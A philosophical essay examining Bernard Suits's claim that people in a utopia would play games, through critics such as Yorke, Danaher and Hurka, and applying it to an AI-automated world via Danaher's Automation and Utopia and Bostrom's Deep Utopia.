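Yorke tries to work out what utopian games could be by asking what Suits's description of Utopia excludes. Nobody can come to harm there, so boxing is out, and Yorke thinks games of deceit such as Diplomacy are too. Suits said Utopians couldn't play poker, because they would have nothing to lose, but could play bridge. Boring games would defeat the purpose, which excludes noughts and crosses, games of pure luck such as snakes and ladders, and chess if the players know every best move. Games that mix skill and luck remain, but Yorke doesn't think we learn much from this. He compares us to a Neanderthal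 who has invented Throw-a-Rock and hopes it will amuse people in the twenty-first century. People who had never lacked anything might find competition brutish, and we might find their cooperative games dull. He concludes that Suits has simply assumed that good enough games exist.

Danaher thinks these exclusions are too strict. Boxing would be harmless if doctors could repair every injury, and bluffing in Diplomacy isn't really lying, since no player expects the truth. A game that eventually becomes boring can still be fun for years, so Utopians need only an endless series of games. And a machine could find a solution to chess that no human could learn. Danaher also thinks we can understand a life without scarcity, because very rich people already live something close to it.

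He seems right about most of this, and Yorke asks for more knowledge than people usually need. A music lover in 1750 could not have described jazz, but she had good reason to expect that later music would be worth hearing. We can expect good new games for the same reason. But we can't infer that anyone will invent games good enough to fill a whole life, and Suits needs such games if they are to be all that Utopians have.

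Life in utopia might also be very long. Suits writes of an "endless and endlessly boring summer", and Yorke notes that machines able to grant any wish could presumably grant immortality. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal person would eventually repeat everything if their character stayed the same, and would in effect become someone else if it kept changing. Sophie-Grace Chappell replies that people can be justifiably bored with one thing only if something else doesn't bore them. If she is right, Utopians who tire of one game must still care about something, though it need not be another game.

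### Would open games hold people's interest?

Rust answers both halves of the dilemma with open games, which Suits discusses in chapter 12. An open game has no goal whose achievement ends it. Suits's example is a ping-pong rally in which both players try to keep the ball in play. Many games of make-believe are also open. Suits thought that open games were essentially cooperative, and that our culture, being based on scarcity, prefers closed games, which end in victory or defeat. Rust argues that we can understand what Utopians would be doing because we already play open games. He also thinks such games could keep an immortal community interested, and he counts designing new games as an open game itself.

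Steffen Borge (2019) is more doubtful. In *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports*, he thinks it is obviously false that Utopians would inevitably play games and sports, but defensible that they might. Human sports satisfy our needs for competition and domination, which Utopians wouldn't have, so they might play or not bother. According to Rust, Borge accepts that we can understand Utopian games but denies that they would "grab our minds and imagination".

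This objection is strongest against competitive games. People can enjoy a rally without wanting to dominate. But a rally with no other aim becomes tedious fairly quickly, so Rust's case depends on richer examples. A group of friends can keep a role-playing game going for years, and musicians can improvise together for most of their lives.

The richer examples, however, look less like games in Suits's sense. Musicians who improvise want the music to continue, but it's hard to say what more efficient means their rules forbid. If anything that people want to keep going counts as an open game, then so do conversation and friendship. Utopians would find those absorbing, but Suits would have shown only that they can be called games.

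### How good is a difficult thing with a trivial goal?

Games could be possible, intelligible and absorbing without being a good way to spend a life. Apart from his argument by elimination, Suits says little about why they are good. Hurka tries to explain this in *Games and the Good*, arguing that playing a good game is valuable because it is difficult.

Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficulty is good. One is that we value achievements, and difficulty is a large part of what makes something an achievement, which is why starting a successful business is one and tying a shoelace usually isn't. The other comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they want. Its users may believe they are climbing Everest or curing cancer, but they aren't doing either. He thinks they lack two related goods: knowledge, in which people's beliefs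 match the world, and achievement, in which people make the world match their aims.

Hurka then gives a simple model of how much an achievement is worth. In it, someone reaches one main goal by way of two intermediate goals, each of which depends on two smaller ones. Each goal she achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every goal below it that served as a means to it. The four smallest goals are therefore worth one unit each, the two intermediate goals three each, and the main goal seven, for a total of seventeen. Seven unconnected achievements would be worth only seven. Hurka doesn't take the numbers literally, but they show why a round of golf, with its drives, bunkers, putts and decisions, might be worth more than a game of rock, paper, scissors.

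The total is the same whether the main goal is curing a disease or getting a ball into a hole. Hurka rejects Aristotle's view that when an activity aims at a product, the product must be better than the activity. He sees games as the clearest counterexample, because their goals are trivial and any value games have must come from the process of reaching those goals. He finds a similar idea in Karl Marx, who expected people to go on working for the sake of the work once nobody needed to. But getting the full value still requires reaching the main goal. In the example, someone who achieves all six subordinate goals but misses the main one gets ten units instead of seventeen. So two chess players can't both get the full value from the same game.

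People who play for love of the game gain a second good. Hurka holds that if something is good, it is also good to love it for what makes it good, so it is good to enjoy a difficult game for its difficulty. This kind of play fits Utopia well, since nobody there needs to play for money.

Hurka's account explains the value of complicated planning better than that of physical effort. Lifting a heavy weight takes strength as well as technique, and Hurka admits that he isn't sure why we admire weightlifting more than pie-eating contests. C. Thi Nguyen objects that difficulty is commonplace, and instead emphasises the aesthetic experiences that players have as they act. Hurka (2022) agrees that these experiences are valuable but doubts that they account for as much of the value of games as Nguyen believes. Nguyen's objection would have less force in Utopia, where people would meet few difficulties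 they had not chosen.

If Hurka is right, games in Utopia would be good even if dancing, friendship and long walks survived alongside them, so his argument supports games better than the elimination does. But Hurka also thinks that, of two equally difficult activities, the one with a valuable goal is better. Liberating a country may take no more skill than winning a chess tournament, yet we rightly admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. Part of the reason is that liberating a country has good consequences, but Hurka argues that it is also a better achievement in itself because its goal is good. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death because of his efforts, his life is better than it would have been if the city had been destroyed.

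Utopians can't have this further good. One of them could play at medicine, using every procedure a doctor uses today, but if a machine could cure the patient at the push of a button, the player wouldn't be saving anyone who would otherwise have died. Hurka doesn't conclude that we should prefer our own world. G. E. Moore had already observed that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, though such compassion is very valuable. Utopia might likewise be better on balance than any world that needs doctors. So even if Suits is right that people in the best world would spend much of their time playing games, he could be wrong that playing games is the best thing a person can do.

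## What does the argument offer a world in which AI does all useful work?

Suits gave his Utopians telepathic machines because his argument depends on a world without work. John Danaher thinks automation could bring about something like that world, and he uses Suits to argue that people should welcome it. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) compares two ways people might live once machines have made them obsolete as workers. In a Cyborg Utopia, they would merge with technology to stay useful. In a Virtual Utopia, which Danaher prefers, they would stop trying to be useful and retreat into virtual worlds that technology sustains. His chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) makes the case for games.

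### Danaher's case for withdrawing into games

Danaher defines work as using your skills for economic reward. He accepts that some people love their jobs and doesn't want to call them deluded, but he objects to the system as a whole. It makes sense for each person to take a job, but when everyone does, most workers end up worse off. Employers have too much power over them, their jobs become less secure, a few people get most of the rewards, and everyone spends their free time trying to stay employable. Danaher thinks technology is making all of this worse.

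Someone could agree with all of this and conclude that we should reform work rather than abolish it. Danaher therefore adds that life without work would be better, as long as a basic income or something similar keeps people out of poverty, because they could do what they most want. He doesn't think this future is inevitable. On Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape (2020), he said that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that a lot depends on how societies respond. But he doubted that people would always find new tasks, citing a study of American industry from 1990 to 2007 in which each robot displaced between three and six workers.

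Machines good enough to abolish dull jobs would also take over science and the relief of suffering, or help so much that the people involved achieved very little. Automation could then free people from work but deprive them of the best things to do with their freedom. Danaher once hoped to solve this by enhancing people so that they could keep up with the machines. He later thought that the technology might not arrive in time, and that if it did, it might make people employable again and send them back to work.

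Danaher proposes that people leave production, discovery and the relief of suffering to machines and give their time to family, friends and games. Because he includes family and friends, he isn't defending Suits's claim that only games would be left.

Danaher takes his definition of a game from Suits but adds that a game must be trivial, in the sense that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. He wants to exclude religion and consumerism, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes as virtual reality games in which people score points. Believers don't think their religion is trivial, so Danaher says they aren't playing. Suits's definition seems to exclude religion already, because believers don't accept its rules just to make an activity possible. The extra condition also has a drawback. Danaher has to say that a craft isn't quite a game while people do it for money, whereas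 Suits can say that a professional golfer is playing golf. This difference would hardly matter in a world without wages.

Danaher gives three arguments for a life of games. Probably the best is that a chess master or a furniture maker who spends years mastering a skill for the love of it is living well. Danaher takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that virtues make sense only within particular activities, and adds that almost any activity can support them if people take it seriously. Commercial pressure gets in the way of craft, for instance when a furniture maker has to turn out cheap tables quickly. But Danaher considers only the pressures that make craft worse, and a furniture maker also learns from customers whose chairs break. If nobody needed her chairs, she could still insist that they bear weight, but nobody else would hold her to that standard.

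His second argument comes from Hannah Arendt, who distinguished labour, which keeps us alive, from work, which builds lasting things, and action, in which people do something new in the company of others. She thought modern life was reducing everything to labour. Danaher argues that games would leave room for work and action, and that people would also have more time for politics. He gives this argument little weight because it depends on accepting Arendt's ranking. Politics also fits poorly into a life of games, since political decisions have consequences and so fail his own test of triviality.

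The third argument is a defence of idleness. Following the philosopher Brian O'Connor, Danaher says idle people are freer because they don't have to please a market or an employer. This is a good reason to want free time, but not a reason to fill it with games. Someone who spends the afternoon in a hammock is just as free as someone who spends it studying chess openings. Suits would answer that the person in the hammock will eventually despair, but Danaher can't easily say this if idleness is a good way to live.

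The most obvious objection is that people would lose something by leaving medicine and science to machines. Danaher replies that there are many human goods and it's hard to rank lives that combine them differently. He also thinks we might be obliged to let machines take over. If self-driving cars were safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving. This is convincing, but it shows only that a surgeon should let a machine operate, and she may still lose something by doing so.

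Other critics worry that people would become selfish and isolated. Danaher's starting point is the *hikikomori*, young people in Japan who shut themselves away at home, though he doesn't recommend living as they do. He answers that work keeps many people from their families, and that withdrawing is selfish only if others need your contribution. That is fair if machines provide for everyone, but it wouldn't excuse people who withdrew before then. He concedes that players would still want fame and status, but points out that amateurs turn up to play every week with little prospect of either.

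### Are achievements inside a game real?

Danaher's last reply to the main objection is that success in a game is real success. Players develop real skills and make real friends, even if the game itself is trivial. Nozick's experience machine, whose users only believe they are achieving things, is a good test of this claim. According to Yorke, Nozick thought we would refuse to use the machine because we want to do things and not just experience doing them, because we want to be a certain kind of person, and because it would confine us to a reality made by people.

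Suppose a user chooses the experience of winning a chess tournament. She hasn't won anything, because she had no opponents and the machine would have given her the trophy whatever she did. But if two people put on headsets and play chess in a virtual castle, one of them really does beat the other, even though the castle isn't real. The winner could have lost, and she knows what she has done. She may also have been patient or brave while playing, which answers Nozick's second reason.

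So Danaher is right about many virtual games, provided that the result depends on the players and they know what they are doing. But how we describe the achievement matters. Someone who reaches the top of a virtual Everest with a handheld controller has really completed a difficult game, but she hasn't climbed a mountain.

Nozick's third reason is harder to answer, because games are man-made. Yorke replies that people whose lives have gone badly may not care much about staying in touch with reality, and that Suits's Utopians live in a world their machines have shaped anyway. He also compares someone who builds a kit car for fun with someone who gets the same experience from Nozick's machine. He says the only difference is that the first person ends up with a car, which is worth very little in a world where anyone can have one by wishing.

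But another difference is that only the first person has built a car. If the value of an activity lies in the process, as Hurka argues, then the process has to take place. On this view, building a car would still be valuable in a world full of free cars, but the machine's user has no car and hasn't built one either.

Nozick also imagined a *result machine*, which could produce any real-world result that you could produce yourself. He thought it would live our lives for us. Yorke notices that Suits's telepathic computers are result machines, and an AI that did all useful work would be one too. He replies to Nozick that anyone who owned such a machine ought to start by curing cancer, and that ordinary machines such as aeroplanes also spare us effort without living our lives for us. Both points seem right. Still, the result machine illustrates what AI could do to achievement better than the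 experience machine does, because people would live undeceived in the real world but find that nothing there depended on them.

### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom (2024) explores this situation in *Deep Utopia*. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was about the dangers of AI, and here he asks what people would live for if AI went well. He calls the result a *post-instrumental condition*, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. People could also change human nature however they liked.

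Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book, explains his distinction between two kinds of redundancy. *Shallow redundancy* means that nobody needs a job. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools would teach them to enjoy things like sport, conversation and the arts. *Deep redundancy* means that people don't need to make an effort even in their own lives. Tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept, and a machine could edit new knowledge into your brain, so there would be no practical reason to go running or learn Italian. Cuthbertson's article *AI and the meaning of life*, based on an interview with Bostrom, adds the example of a machine so good at raising children that parents would harm their child slightly by doing it themselves.

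Danaher mostly addresses shallow redundancy, while Suits, whose Utopians already know everything, is closer to the deep kind. Suits says that Utopians would go mad without games, but he doesn't let them redesign themselves. Bostrom's Utopians could have their boredom removed, so they wouldn't need games to cure it. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, says the worry is then that people might feel happy and fulfilled when they had no good reason to. Games might still give them something worth being pleased about.

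Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom has "five rings of defence" against a life without purpose: pleasure, rich experience, autotelic activity, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom starts with nothing and adds good things one at a time. He begins with pleasure, which he suspects may be the most important. Next he adds experiences worth taking pleasure in, such as contemplating beauty or understanding a truth. He adds artificial purposes only after these, meaning goals that people adopt to have something to strive for.

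His example is golf, which he describes much as Suits does. People in utopia would have to build something like Suits's constitutive rules into their goals, because otherwise they could ask a machine to do everything.

Suits and Bostrom therefore agree about how games could survive, but they disagree about what else would. Unlike Suits, Bostrom counts pleasure as part of what makes life worth living, so in his view someone who lies on a beach admiring the sea already has a good deal of what matters. This seems more plausible, and it doesn't require games to be good enough to fill a whole life.

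He also admits that artificial purposes are "fake purposes in some sense", since nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. He thinks other people can provide more genuine ones. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, you have a purpose that no machine can fulfil for you. Traditions are similar, because a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping its traditions up. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, gives the example of a wedding speech. The couple might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written it, however good it was.

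Alexander finds some of this gimmicky. In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save from sadness. He is right that this looks contrived, and he prefers the example of playing in a World Cup that your community cares about. But the wedding speech isn't contrived, because the couple want to hear what their friend has to say about them, and they can't get that from anyone else. Like the hand-knitted scarf that posed a problem for Suits's argument, the speech takes effort but isn't a game, because the friend writes it herself for the couple's sake. If Bostrom is right that such purposes would be common, people would still have things to strive for besides games.

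A life with all this might still lack meaning. Hammerton reports that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a post-instrumental condition could not do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh the pleasures of utopia against the meaning it might lack. The criticism is fair, because without some way of weighing them we can't tell whether Bostrom has described a utopia or only a very comfortable place. Alexander complains that the book contains several short stories but none set in deep utopia. He isn't sure he could write one in which the characters' lives seemed both happy and meaningful. Yorke similarly doubted whether we can understand the games of Suits's Utopia.

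### Climbing Everest when a machine could lift you there

Alexander uses Everest to explain why Bostrom thinks people would still have challenges in utopia. A Utopian could ask to be teleported to the summit, but people today can already hire a helicopter, and everyone regards that as cheating. Suits had made the same point about Hillary, and it would still hold if machines were better.

The machines make it easier for a climber to give up. Halfway up, cold and exhausted, a Utopian could drop her rule against using them and be home in bed a moment later. This doesn't obviously spoil the climb. A marathon runner can also stop whenever she likes, and finishing is impressive partly because she didn't. But the Utopian can't experience having to get herself down through a storm because nobody is coming to help, so if courage requires real danger, she can't show much of it.

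Bostrom briefly suggests setting aside places where the machines would not help, so that death there would be real. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but he asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse, changes her mind and begs for rescue. If the machines rescue her, she was never in much danger, but if they don't, a society that could easily save her is letting her die for a game.

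Danger also wouldn't give many people what they miss in games, which is being needed. It makes a climb matter more to the climber, but not to anyone else. A mountaineer may face the same storm as a mountain rescuer, but only the rescuer is needed. People who want to be needed are more likely to get that from the friends and communities in Bostrom's last ring of defence.

A bigger problem for sport is that Utopians could change their bodies. Someone might ask the machines to make her strong enough to run up Everest in half an hour. Alexander imagines weightlifting in a world that fully understands genes and training. A computer could predict exactly how much each lifter could lift in a year's time, and the winner would be whoever missed the fewest training sessions. If people could buy robot bodies, the richest would win. Alexander thinks it would become hard even to say what counted as an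 unfair advantage.

Rules could deal with some of this. In some sailing competitions everyone uses the same design of boat, and Utopians could similarly agree on a standard body. Prediction is also less of a threat than Alexander suggests, because you still have to lift a weight even if a computer knows that you can. Plenty of people run marathons knowing roughly what time they will get. Spectators would lose more than players if results were predictable. People still play chess decades after computers became better at it than any human, but most of them also have jobs and families, so their example doesn't show that a life could consist mainly of chess.

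Competition would still offer people victory, which machines can't supply. Victory would stay scarce because not everyone can come first in a contest, however advanced technology becomes, as Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). Bostrom makes the same point about two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. A machine could build the yacht, but people would have to earn victory in a race by running it. Most of them would lose, however. Climbing is better in this respect, since one person's success doesn't prevent anyone else's.

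Alexander finally wonders whether people might want to forget that they lived in utopia. You could spend a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769, with little or no memory of your earlier life. He then asks whether this has already happened, which is more or less the Grasshopper's dream. Yorke similarly suggests saving Suits's Utopia from collapse by giving people games so immersive that they mistake them for necessary work.

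This would make the purposes feel real. If the simulation responded to Napoleon's decisions, his victories might depend on his skill. But he would be wrong about nearly everything he was doing, since there would be no France to defend and perhaps no enemy soldiers. The two chess players in the virtual castle know they are playing a game, and this is a large part of why their achievement passes Nozick's test. Someone who objects that artificial purposes aren't real has no reason to be satisfied with forgetting that they are artificial.
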